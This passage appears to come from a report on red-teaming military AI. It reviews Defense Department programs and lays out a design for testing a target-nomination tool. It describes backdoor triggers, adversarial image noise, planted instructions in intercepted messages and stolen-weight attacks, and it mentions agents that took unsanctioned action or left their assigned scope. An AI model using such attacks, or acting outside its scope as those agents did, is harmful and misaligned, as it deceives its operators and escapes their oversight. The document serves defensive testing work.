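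### Two early proposals

In 2021 DeHenre, an Air Force intelligence officer and recent fellow at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, proposed a single AI red team for the whole department. It would attack the department's models, show how their failures could affect operations and recommend ways to make them more robust. DeHenre expected the team to depend on outside specialists at first, but wanted the department to lead and staff it, arguing that the military should not outsource some parts of warfare. A national commission on AI had just warned that decision-makers were giving too little priority to attacks on AI systems.

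A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied how the Air Force should test AI. In *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), it concluded that the most likely attacks on AI would come through ordinary cyber access, so ordinary cyber defense should come first. It also wanted red teams and testers to work closely together, with red teams discovering new attacks and testers then checking systems against them.

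The committee was especially worried about backdoors, a form of data poisoning in which the model fails only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular mark painted on a roof. Testers can't try every possible mark, so they may never find the backdoor. The committee suggested building a monitor to detect drops in the model's performance, then planting a backdoor to test the monitor. This is practical, but it works only if the attack lowers overall performance. A trigger that hid one warehouse and changed nothing else would probably go undetected.

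In March 2025, the department still had no team like the one DeHenre wanted. That month, Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian briefed companies on a new program. Bastian (2025) told them in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that operational AI red teaming "does not exist" and that no organization in the department had proper guidelines for certifying or accrediting AI red teams. By then, however, another office had finished an experiment with chatbots.

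### The medical chatbot pilot

The department's Chief Digital and AI Office ran the pilot in the fall of 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. According to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025), more than 200 people took part, including clinicians and health-care analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the department's medical university and the military services. They compared how three popular language models summarized clinical notes and answered medical questions.

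DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025) gives the best account of the procedure. The organizers asked the volunteer participants to imitate real situations, such as summarizing a patient's record or seeking clinical advice, but to invent the patients. The organizers hid the models' names to prevent bias and kept the participants anonymous.

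The volunteers produced more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases. A department spokesperson told DefenseScoop that some of the biases concerned demographics, which could mean, for example, that a chatbot gave different advice to two patients who differed only in age or sex. The spokesperson would not name the models or say much more. The department's announcement, reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, does not break the findings down by model, type or severity, so outsiders can't tell which of the three models did best or whether any of them was good enough to use.

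The office planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for testing future products. It also said the findings would shape policy, and that it was writing a playbook to help other parts of the department run similar exercises. Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* describes a different format the office had already tried in the spring of 2024, a "bias bounty" that offered money to people who found unknown risks in language models, beginning with open-source chatbots.

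The pilot was a red-team exercise only in the loose sense that AI companies use. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed recent exercises and research and found major questions about what the term means. They thought the practice could be valuable but warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk verged on "security theater". Public accounts of the pilot mention no particular enemy for the volunteers to imitate, and they acted more like expert users. This was useful because a doctor can see that a summary has left out a drug allergy, which a cyber red teamer might miss, but a doctor is unlikely to think of hiding an instruction to the chatbot in a laboratory report.

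### Why 800 findings is not a failure rate

The department did not publish how many conversations participants had with the models, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate. The 200 participants produced 800 findings, or about four each. Assuming no conversation produced more than one finding, the models would have failed in 16% of conversations if each participant had 25, or 1.6% if each had 250.

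The same problem affects comparisons between models. Suppose volunteers report 500 problems in 5,000 conversations with one model and 200 problems in 1,000 conversations with another. The second model has fewer reported problems but twice as many per conversation.

The total also depends on how the organizers count duplicates. If 16 people report the same fault, it could count once or 16 times, so 800 findings might represent anything from 50 to 800 distinct faults. Duplicates can also help estimate how many faults remain unfound. Suppose two groups work separately, one finding 40 distinct faults and the other 30, with 20 in common. The second group found half of the first group's faults. If its 30 faults are also half of all the faults, there are about 60 in total. The groups have found 50 between them, so about ten remain. That estimate is probably too low, because both groups will tend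 to find the easy faults.

Severity matters even more. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy could kill someone, yet it could count as a single finding, the same as a summary that repeats a sentence and wastes a few seconds.

Even a carefully calculated rate from the pilot would not predict how often a chatbot would fail in a clinic, because the volunteers were looking for problems. To estimate the failure rate in a clinic, testers would need a representative sample of ordinary requests. They could give every request to all three models and ask clinicians to score the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

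The benchmark datasets might help with this, but they could have their own bias. If the office built them from the mistakes of three models from 2024, they would be most difficult for those models and might miss newer models' mistakes. Organizers outside the military have also tried to move beyond collecting individual failures. CSET (2024) reports that an event at that year's DEF CON hacker conference simulated a realistic evaluation instead of a search for one-off prompts.

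### GARD and the problem of deceptive images

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, has concentrated instead on the danger that an enemy could deliberately deceive a model. Its earlier program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), was already running when DeHenre wrote in 2021. GARD's researchers aimed to identify models' vulnerabilities, work out what makes a model robust and encourage better defenses.

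In the standard example of such deception, researchers at Google added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda, which caused a well-known image model to identify the animal as a gibbon.

A simplified example shows why this works. A model scores an image by multiplying each of its 150,000 color values by a weight and adding the results. An attacker who knows the weights can change every value slightly, in whichever direction raises the score for "gibbon". If each change adds only 0.0001, together they add 15, which may be enough to change the answer. Random noise of the same strength would raise the score in some places and lower it in others, so the changes would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical shift of about 0.04 (0.0001 × √150,000). A tester who adds random noise could therefore conclude that a model is robust when an attacker could fool it easily.

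Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had studied such images for more than a decade but had made little progress on protecting models against them. Their assessment covers the whole field, of which GARD was only one part.

It was also unclear how much these attacks would matter in a war. Researchers had usually tested them in laboratories, often with full knowledge of the model and complete control over the image. An enemy who wants to fool a drone has to put a printed pattern in a field, where glare, rain, distance and the camera's angle may stop it from working. DARPA started its next program to find out whether the attacks would still work under these conditions.

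### SABER's plan for an operational AI red team

DARPA's SABER program aims to create an AI red team that others in the department can copy, along with the tools and procedures it needs, according to the solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). Companies develop the attacks, and a government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures their effects.

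The team can combine physical tricks, hacking and electronic warfare, which uses radio waves and other emissions to interfere with sensors. For example, it might break into a network and steal a model's weights, use them to design a pattern that confuses the model, and place the printed pattern along a vehicle's route. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian criticized earlier work for focusing too much on the model and neglecting the sensors, data links and surroundings that an enemy could also manipulate.

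However, every attack must work through the AI. For example, the team may tamper with a model so that it steers a vehicle off course, but may not take over the steering directly. This restriction makes sense for research on AI, since ordinary cyber red teams can already test the steering controls, but a complete assessment would have to include both kinds of attack.

DARPA will not give the red team passwords, model weights or backdoors before an exercise. It plans to vary how much the team knows about a system, from everything to almost nothing, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). DARPA can then measure how much the extra knowledge helps, which should help address the old complaint that testers know more than an enemy would.

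There are two exercises, each lasting nine months and including four one-week experiments. In one exercise, the team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the other, it tries to make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The first experiment in each exercise uses only existing tools, to provide a baseline.

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness as

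R = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between zero and one. The weights a, b and c add to one and reflect how much each factor matters. A team scores well if its attack does a lot of damage quickly and cheaply. DARPA wants R to rise 10% above the baseline by the second experiment, 20% by the third and 40% by the fourth.

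The formula allows a team to improve its score without doing more damage. In this invented example, the three weights are equal:

| | Baseline | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's speed under attack, as a share of normal (P) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Time (T) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Cost (C) | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Effectiveness (R) | 1.67 | 2.34 |

The score rises by just over 40%, though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. The improvement is still real, because an enemy could repeat an attack more often if it is quick and needs few resources. But a commander deciding whether to trust the vehicle would need to see all three factors, since an attack with a weak effect could still score high.

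### Where SABER stands in 2026

DARPA asked for full proposals by May 2025, but BAE Systems, a large defense contractor, won its contract only on February 1, 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) values the contract at about $3.9 million, and HigherGov (2026) lists its end date as January 31, 2028. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. The company is developing physical attacks and will take part in field tests.

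If DARPA counts its 24-month schedule from the start of BAE's contract, the ground-vehicle exercise began in June 2026 and will end in February 2027, with its four experiments in June, August, November and February. The drone exercise would then end in November 2027.

The public may never see much of what the exercises find, because participants need secret clearances and researchers need DARPA's approval before they publish anything.

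SABER will also leave most questions about decision-support systems unanswered, because DARPA limited it to AI that classifies or detects things and excluded language models. The intelligence staff studying the warehouse could still use the results for the model that picks out vehicles in satellite images, but not for the language model that reads their reports. The results could also be useful to the staff because DARPA plans to judge the red team partly by how it affects the decisions of a human supervising the system.

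DARPA is not using SABER to make the tested systems safer, although the red team will give their developers feedback. It addresses defenses in other work. In June 2026 it published research challenges on security and reliability, drawing partly on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies (DARPA, 2026).

### Trials of decision tools

The Air Force has tested AI that advises people, but mainly to see whether it helps. Since 2025 it has run experiments near Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Military crews use AI tools to manage simulated battles while software developers work beside them and adjust the tools. In one experiment, the AI recommended targets.

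ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a two-week event that the Air Force Research Laboratory helped lead. A Space Force officer commanded a mixed crew, and researchers collected data on workload. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports on a June 2026 experiment that combined tools from earlier sprints.

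Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force group behind the experiments, told Osborn (2026), in *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack From 10 Minutes*, that all the hypotheses for 2025 had proved true to varying degrees, including that AI was ready for use. Ohlund's group is promoting the tools, so his positive assessment is weak evidence of how reliable the tools are.

None of these accounts describes anyone feeding the AI false data, planting instructions in its documents or otherwise trying to make it give bad advice. A tool could do very well in such a trial and still recommend whatever an enemy wanted. The experiments on escalation and automation bias are more informative about bad advice, but they used models in invented crises, a simple aircraft-spotting task and a replica of a targeting system. The medical pilot tested chatbots that advise people, but most of its findings are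 unpublished. There is therefore very little public evidence on how well a military decision-support system would withstand a determined attacker.

### What cyber red teaming can teach

AI red teams could avoid some of these weaknesses by borrowing methods that cyber red teams have developed over decades. Sinha and colleagues, mostly from Carnegie Mellon University and its Pentagon-funded Software Engineering Institute, recommend starting with a threat model, which serves the same purpose as a cyber red team's threat profile.

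Without a threat model, testers can spend weeks on attacks that no enemy would bother with. Critics of AI red teaming often cite elaborate prompts that get a chatbot to reveal something anyone could find with a web search. The enemy wants the Americans to overlook its missiles at the warehouse by the river port. It can paint the roof and send misleading radio messages, but it can't type into the analyst's chat window. An instruction hidden in an intercepted message therefore deserves more of the team's time than a clever prompt that only the analyst could enter.

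AI red teams also need rules of engagement. AI companies' terms of use often don't protect people who attack a model in good faith. A company might suspend a military team's account partway through a test, so the contract should include the company's consent to testing, as contracts for cloud services do.

The rules should also specify who tells other organizations about a flaw. Sinha and colleagues describe researchers who found a way to extract training data from an OpenAI model. The researchers reported the flaw and OpenAI fixed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. The department buys models from several companies, so a team that finds a flaw in one should try the same attack on the others.

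Cyber red teams also have better tools than AI red teams. They can use well-maintained software that logs each step and lets another tester repeat it. Many AI red-teaming tools began as research code that nobody maintains, and they tend to test the model but ignore the software around it. Microsoft's testers favor attacking whole systems as a real enemy would, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025).

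### Where the comparison breaks down

Even with good tools, a language model's behavior won't be fully repeatable. The same malicious prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, whereas a stolen password normally works until someone changes it.

Repairs are harder to check when an attack works only some of the time. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time. A developer claims to have fixed the flaw, and a tester repeats the attack five times without success. Even if the developer changed nothing, there was a 59% chance of that result (0.9^5). To reduce that chance below 5%, the tester must try at least 29 times. A report on an AI flaw should therefore give the number of attempts as well as the number of successes.

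Some flaws in AI systems cannot be repaired. A programmer can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, but nobody knows how to make an image model immune to deceptive patterns. Cybersecurity has permanent problems too, so the difference is one of degree. Sinha and colleagues give the example of Spectre, a family of weaknesses in the design of modern processors. Companies block the known attacks, make new ones harder to carry out and add other layers of protection.

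They recommend treating an unfixable AI weakness the same way, by recording it as a general class and listing each working attack separately. That would change the plan of actions and milestones that follows a red-team report. The staff could set a date for blocking one malicious message, but not for making their language model immune to planted instructions, so the entry for the whole class would have to stay open, with safeguards listed beside it. For example, the staff could require an analyst to read the original reports behind any recommendation to strike, so that fooling the model would not be enough to cause one.

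The largest difference is that AI can cause harm when no one is attacking it. A threat model is therefore little help in finding a chatbot that gives women worse medical advice than men. Testers need people who understand the work, such as the pilot's clinicians, and enough ordinary cases to reveal a pattern. Sinha and colleagues accept this and suggest consulting outside experts when a test covers harm to people or society.

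They also consider AI agents that act against their developers' intentions. The software itself is then the adversary, and they compare defending against it to the way organizations defend against disloyal employees. In 2025 they judged that such systems appeared to pose very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial tests. That view is out of date, because the UK AI Security Institute has since caught agents taking unsanctioned action against real organizations during a cyber evaluation. A red team that only attacks an AI agent from outside could miss this behavior completely, so it would also have to watch what the agent does when nobody is attacking it.

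## Designing a red-team exercise for an AI decision-support system

The Instruction contains no procedure for attacking an AI system, so a program office that wants one has to build it from existing practice. Cyber red teaming offers methods for imitating an enemy, keeping the exercise secret and setting its limits. The department's guidance on testing AI covers the statistics and the human operators. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a defense information center for cybersecurity, listed an appendix on cyber testing of AI-enabled systems as due online in August 2025, so the office should check whether this more specific advice is available before planning the exercise.

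Suppose the intelligence staff watching the river port is about to receive a target-nomination tool that reads satellite images, intercepted messages and lists of known sites, and proposes sites to strike. An analyst approves or rejects each proposal, and the approved ones go to the commander. The program office wants to red-team this process before the staff depends on it.

### State the decision to protect

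The office should start from a decision, in this case the analyst's choice to send a site to the commander.

The office could test only the language model, which is inexpensive and lets a tester make thousands of attempts overnight and trace each failure to its source. But an analyst might spot some of those failures at once, and might be misled by an answer that looked harmless in the laboratory. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, complain that testing has concentrated on the technical product and neglected how it fits in with its operators, even though that fit may affect its performance. Testing the model alone is still a sensible first stage, provided the office doesn't present the result as an assessment of the staff's decisions.

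The office should also define failure before it sees any results. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses a hypothetical detector of chemical attacks to show the danger of relying on one measure. If the contract rewards the developer only for catching attacks, the detector will learn to raise the alarm too readily, perhaps so often that troops can't use it. A nomination tool has the opposite problem. If it is judged only on whether it avoids nominating schools, it can pass by nominating nothing.

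So the office sets two requirements. Enemy manipulation may raise the share of cases in which analysts approve a wrong site by no more than five percentage points, and analysts must still approve at least 80% of the real missile stores.

### Choose the enemy and its access

The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) requires tests to account for both the most likely and the most dangerous actions an adversary might take. For an AI tool, these depend largely on what the adversary can access.

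| Starting access | What the team can test | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, beyond what sensors and intercepts pick up | Decoys and false messages | The enemy does not have to break in | Believable fakes take time to prepare |
| A stolen analyst's account | Altered site lists and reports | Probably the easiest way to reach the AI | Overlaps with an ordinary cyber test |
| Control of the model | Whether the staff would notice a corrupted tool | Covers the most dangerous case | Doesn't show whether an enemy could gain that control |

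The National Academies judged that attackers would most likely reach an AI system through ordinary cyber access, so the office should include an attacker with a stolen account in the exercise. It should also include an outside enemy who has no account, because better passwords don't prevent someone from trying to fool the system with a decoy parked beside a warehouse.

An enemy might have planted a backdoor in the model, and the red team could spend the whole exercise looking for one and find nothing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research suggesting that such hidden behavior can survive red teaming. The team would learn more by assuming that a backdoor exists. The organizers replace some of the tool's answers with wrong ones and see whether the analysts notice. Cyber red teams take a similar shortcut when they start inside a network because breaking in would take too long.

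### Add trouble that no enemy causes

An exercise with only attacks would miss the errors that arise by themselves. The office could add cases like these:

- **Old data.** The site list still shows a military warehouse, but a school took over the building three years ago.
- **Unfamiliar weather.** Ice covers the port, and the developers trained the image model without any pictures from below freezing.
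- **Slow change.** Dirt builds up on a lens, or an update to a sensor's software alters every image slightly.
- **A lost connection.** The intercepted messages stop arriving, and the tool keeps answering from what it already has.
- **Hurry.** The target is about to move, and the only weapon within reach has a larger blast radius. Rosen and Anderson-Samways use this situation in an invented example, in which officers must weigh the chance of losing the target against the greater danger to civilians.
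- **A reworded question.** The analyst asks the same thing with a synonym, and the answer should not change.

The weather and sensor cases are based on warnings from the National Academies, which also say that AI models can't reliably detect when their input is unlike anything in their training data. The tool may therefore report the same confidence for the frozen port as for a familiar one.

The conclusions the office can draw depend on how it chooses its test cases. To estimate ordinary performance, testers vary conditions such as visibility and region according to a plan, then estimate how the tool would perform under the conditions in between. This works if performance changes smoothly, but the Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that the performance of machine-learning models often doesn't. A tool might identify the warehouse correctly at two kilometers' visibility and at ten,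 but fail at six because haze hides one edge of the roof.

Testers have to search for a system's worst performance, using each result to choose the next input. Red teamers are good at this, but the failures they find can't count toward the system's average performance, because they chose the inputs to make it fail. The office should keep the red team's cases and the planned cases in separate files and report them separately.

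### Assemble the team

Four kinds of expertise are necessary, and a weakness in any one of them leaves a particular gap.

| Member | Job | What the team would miss without this person |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operator | Reaches the accounts, site lists and data feeds | Whether an enemy could really put false evidence in front of the tool |
| Machine-learning specialist | Looks for inputs that the models handle badly and works out why | Weaknesses that don't exist in ordinary software |
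| Intelligence analyst | Writes believable cases and establishes the right answers | Whether a trained analyst would fall for the deception |
| Human-factors researcher, who studies how people work with machines | Designs the operators' sessions and measures workload and trust | Why an analyst approved a wrong site |

One person might cover two jobs, but the analyst who writes the cases can't also be one of the operators under test. The Department of War requires cyber testers to be independent of a system's developers. The same rule makes sense here, though the developers should help interpret the logs because they know the tool best.

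The human-factors researcher helps the team measure how well operators understand the situation. The other three members can produce an impressive list of attacks without the researcher, but they would probably judge the operators' understanding by asking them about it afterward. In its guidebook, the department recommends measures that go beyond self-reports. For example, the researcher could blank the screen halfway through a case and ask the analyst what stands next to the warehouse.

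The department does not require a certified cyber red team for testing on a closed range, which is an isolated network built for tests. Because certified teams are scarce, the office should request one only for work that must happen on a live network.

### Live network or replica

A live network has real data feeds, interruptions and defenders, but it also serves a real commander, and an undetected false target nomination could kill people. The Department of War tells testers to use a range instead of a live system if they identify safety risks, unacceptable effects on missions or a possible loss of data, all of which could apply to a targeting tool.

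A replica also lets the team break things, restore them and try again. Its main drawback is that its data can be too clean. If every report arrives on time and the site list is up to date, the tool and its operators will do better than they would at the port. The office can reduce this problem by replaying recorded data from a busy week, including its gaps and duplicates.

Testers still need the live network to answer some questions, such as whether an intruder could reach the list of known sites. With the authorizing official's permission, a certified red team can test this without touching a target by adding a harmless mark to an unused field. The department allows testers to divide an attack into separate events if a complete one would be too dangerous, as long as the combined data supports the same evaluation. The live test shows whether an intruder could alter the list, and the replica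 shows how an altered list would affect the analysts' decisions. Neither shows whether the network's defenders would have interrupted the attack in between, so the office should time how long the live team stays undetected.

### How much to tell the operators

Operators who know that 40 of the next 80 cases contain a trick will check every case. That suits purple teaming, but in a test it would make them look more careful than they usually are.

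Operators who are not told about the red teaming behave most naturally, but they may feel cheated when they find out and may then distrust the tool for the wrong reasons. An exercise that secretly records people's mistakes may also count as human-subjects research, which would require an ethics review.

A reasonable compromise is to tell the operators that the exercise may include misleading material, but not how much or when. They will still be somewhat more alert than usual, so the measured error rate will probably be too low. The comparison between clean and manipulated cases will be less affected, because the operators are equally alert in both. If the office has enough operators, it can give half of them a stronger warning and see how much difference that makes.

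### Automated or human attackers

Automated attackers are best for running many tests. They can try thousands of variations on a deceptive report and repeat exactly the same set after an update. But according to the department's guidebook, the available tools for automated, step-by-step attacks all assume that an approved simulation already exists, so an office without one would need to get one before using these tools.

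Human attackers can judge better than automated ones what an enemy would want and what an analyst would believe. An automated attacker might find that a string of nonsense characters changes the tool's answer, but an analyst who opened the report would see the nonsense. There seems to be no good public comparison of human and automated attackers on a military decision-support system, so the choice between them depends more on reasoning than on evidence.

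The office can use both in sequence. Software first attacks the tool alone for several days. The team's analyst then picks the successful attacks that a real enemy could deliver and turns them into cases for the operators. If the software is an AI agent, its machine should be able to reach only the replica, because agents in other tests have acted outside their assigned scope.

### Set the limits

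The written rules for the exercise could be fairly short:

- The replica has no connection through which a nomination could reach a real targeting system.
- Every invented site carries a hidden label, so that staff who come across it later can tell that it is false.
- The team may attack any part of the tool, including parts that the office expects to fail.
- The human-factors researcher can end a session if it is harming an operator.
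- Successful attacks go into a restricted file, because an enemy could use them.

The third rule follows the department's own rule for cyber tests, which bars planners from leaving out a component because they know it will fail, and bars testers from later changing the plan for that reason. Without such a rule, an office under pressure to deliver could drop the language model from the exercise and call the rest a success.

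### Run the exercise

Before any attack, the team records how the tool performs normally and checks the replica for intruders and malicious code. It also freezes and records the version of every model, the instructions given to the language model and the documents it can retrieve. If the supplier updates the model during the exercise, the results from before and after the update come from different versions of the tool.

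The tool then works through every case without an operator, which takes little time and shows where the tool goes wrong by itself. Next, operators use the tool to work through the cases in random order, at a normal pace in some sessions and a rushed pace in others. Software records which reports they open, how long they take and what they decide.

The choice of operators can ruin the result. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense advises testers to use representative troops and avoid engineers, contractors and hand-picked ("golden") crews. A script does similar damage. If the organizers give each operator a card with instructions to open the cited report, compare it with the latest photograph and then decide, every operator will open the report, and the office will never learn that tired analysts skip it. Operators should have only the instructions they would have at the port.

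The department also recommends time for unscripted free play. For example, an analyst might start asking the tool to write the justification for a site before deciding whether to approve it. No planned case would have included this habit, which could be the most dangerous one on the staff.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The team writes 80 cases, each about one site, and chooses 40 of them at random to manipulate, because otherwise the manipulated cases might be harder to begin with. Eight operators review ten different cases each, five clean and five manipulated. The tool makes an error if it nominates a site that is not a legitimate target. The operator catches the error by rejecting the nomination.

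| | Clean cases | Manipulated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 40 | 40 |
| Tool errors | 3 (7.5%) | 12 (30%) |
| Errors that operators caught | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong sites approved | 2 (5%) | 7 (17.5%) |

Manipulation seems to have raised the rate of wrong approvals by 12.5 percentage points, but with so few cases that could be luck. An approximate 95% interval for the difference is

0.125 ± 1.96 × √(0.175 × 0.825/40 + 0.05 × 0.95/40) = 0.125 ± 0.136

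or from about −1 to 26 points. If manipulation made no difference at all, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 15% of the time.

The office had decided to accept no more than five points. The interval includes values well below and far above that limit, so the tool has neither passed nor failed. Reporting only that the exercise found "no significant effect" would be a serious mistake, because the same data is consistent with manipulation causing the tool to show the commander a wrong site in an extra quarter of cases.

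Each of the seven approvals still shows that a particular deception got past both the tool and a trained analyst, which is enough for the office to start repairs. The office needs more cases only to estimate how often this would happen.

### How many cases are enough

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 12.5 points, the office needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.175 × 0.825 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.125² ≈ 97

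cases of each kind, or more than twice as many as it ran.

Even that is too few if the same people judge many cases, because one careless operator can account for several errors. A standard correction multiplies the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases of one kind that each operator judges and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from zero (no similarity) to one (complete similarity). If ρ is 0.05, eight operators would have to judge a total of about 234 cases of each kind, while twenty would need only about 122, so it is usually better to find more operators than to give the same ones more work. These figures are somewhat cautious, since each operator judges both kinds of case and a habit of approving everything would affect both.

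Twenty operators is a lot to ask of a busy command, but each would need only about two hours if they split the 244 cases and spent ten minutes per case.

### Why to measure the tool and the operators separately

The rate of wrong approvals is the product of two others, the rate at which the tool errs and the share of its errors that operators miss. In the manipulated cases that is 12/40 × 7/12, or 17.5%. Quite different problems can give the same product:

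| Tool errors in 40 manipulated cases | Caught | Wrong sites approved | What to repair first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 7 | Both the tool and the analysts' checks |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | The analysts' checks, since they caught nothing |
| 28 | 21 | 7 | The tool, because the analysts are doing most of its work |

An office that knew only the combined rate could easily spend its money on the wrong fix. In the last row, more training would achieve little, and the analysts might be less vigilant during a busy week.

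Measuring the tool and the staff separately also gives a clearer result from the same number of cases. The tool's error rate rose by 22.5 points under manipulation, with an interval of about 6 to 39 points. The office can therefore already tell the developers that the deceptions work on the tool, but it can't yet tell the commander how much they affect the staff.

The team can use the logs to narrow down the repair further. Suppose that in five of the seven missed cases the analyst never opened the report behind the nomination. If the link was hard to find, the designers should move it. If the link was obvious but the analyst had 40 cases waiting, the staff needs more people or fewer nominations. If analysts instead opened the report and believed it, they need training in how an enemy might deceive them.

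To repair the tool itself, developers can have it compare each listed site with a recent photograph, or screen incoming documents for instructions. They can also add a monitor that hands unusual cases to a simpler, more dependable method or to a person. The Department of Defense describes this arrangement in its guidebook but warns that it creates new ways to fail. The monitor may not recognize an unusual case, and a person who rarely has to step in may be slow to do so.

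The office must then test the tool and the analysts together again, because improving one can weaken the other. Suppose the developers halve the tool's errors, from 12 to six. If analysts still missed seven errors in every 12, they would approve three or four wrong sites instead of seven. But people tend to check a reliable machine less, and if the analysts now caught only one error in six, they would approve five.

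A third group of operators working without the tool would be useful for comparison. If they approved only three wrong sites in the 40 manipulated cases, the tool would be making the staff easier to deceive, and the office would have to decide whether the extra speed was worth that risk.

The example's weakest evidence is about how well the analysts catch errors. They caught five of 12, and the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 15% to 72%. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points would take about 96 tool errors. The organizers could get these by replaying errors recorded when the tool worked alone, but errors that come too often put people on their guard. The tool was wrong in 15 of the 80 cases here, or 19%, which is probably far more often than a staff would tolerate in service. At a more realistic error rate of 1%, the analysts would have to judge about 9,600 cases to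 see 96 errors. That is too many for any exercise, so any estimate of how well analysts catch rare errors will probably be too high.

### Report consequences

The medical chatbot pilot showed that the number of successful prompts means little by itself, even though a red team attacking a language model can easily report hundreds.

The office should count decisions that went wrong and rank them by what would have followed. Approving an empty warehouse wastes a missile, while approving an apartment block could kill dozens of people. Here is how one invented finding might read:

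> An outsider who can transmit a radio message can cause the staff to approve a civilian site. The false message changed the tool's answer in 14 of 20 attempts. Of the three analysts who saw the result, two approved the site, a clinic, without opening the original message. The finding applies to the model and settings in use on May 12. The developers can screen messages before the model reads them, and the staff can require an analyst to read the original before approving any site that depends on a single message. Repeating the 20 attempts would test the screening, and a session with new analysts would test the reading requirement.

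The report should also explain the tool's correct answers. An AI tool can reach a good outcome without valid reasons, so the department advises testers to check the reasons for its decision. The tool answered correctly in 28 of the 40 manipulated cases. In some of them it may have considered the false report and discounted it. In others it may never have retrieved the report, so the deception was not tested. The office should use the logs to identify any cases in which the false report did not reach the model, and repeat them.

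The exercise should also protect operators. If the report names the analysts who approved the clinic as a target, the next group will reject every target to be safe, and the staff will miss real missile stores.

### When to test again

These results apply only to the version of the tool, the data and the people tested. They can go out of date as soon as the supplier releases a new model, and the office may not notice the change because the screen looks the same.

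The Department of Defense already requires program managers to set criteria for further testing after an AI-enabled system enters service, although the manual in question excludes language models. For cyber testing, the Department of War lists changes that call for a new assessment, including software releases, new methods of attack, changes to connected systems and changes in how a unit uses the system. These triggers adapt both ideas to the nomination tool:

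| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model or model version | All stored cases on the tool alone, then a session with operators, before the staff uses it |
| New instructions, settings or document collections | All stored cases on the tool alone |
| A new data feed or an update to a sensor's software | The cases that use that source, with fresh examples |
| A new region, enemy or type of target | New cases, then a full exercise |
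| A redesigned screen, or the loss of a third of the trained analysts | A session with operators |
| A new kind of attack on any similar model | That attack, on the tool alone and then with operators if it works |
| A wrong approval in service, or a near miss | The same case and several variations |
| An unexplained change in how often analysts reject nominations | An investigation, then whichever test fits the cause |
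| Twelve months without a full exercise | A full exercise |

The thresholds of a third and 12 months are judgment calls. The rejection rate varies from week to week by chance, so its threshold should be calculated. If analysts normally reject 8% of 500 weekly nominations, they will reject about 40, with a standard deviation of about six. Fewer than 22 or more than 58 rejections would be more than three standard deviations from normal, which should seldom happen by chance. A fall could mean that the tool has improved or that the analysts have stopped checking. The office can't tell which from the rate alone, so it should plant a few known errors in a training session and see whether anyone catches them.

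The department's 30-day aim for new models leaves enough time to repeat an exercise but not to design one. If a replica and a file of cases are ready, the tool could work through the cases in about a day, and 20 operators could finish their session in an afternoon. Most of the cost is in the first exercise, so the office should pay to maintain the replica between exercises.

It should also keep part of the case file from the developers, who would otherwise be likely to fix those particular cases. Some cases should be new each time, because returning analysts will remember the clinic from earlier exercises.

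The Department of Defense wants testers to support the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode when an AI system performs badly. The supplier of a commercial language model may have withdrawn the earlier version by the time the staff finds that the new one does worse, so the contract should require the supplier to keep the earlier version available until the new one has passed testing.
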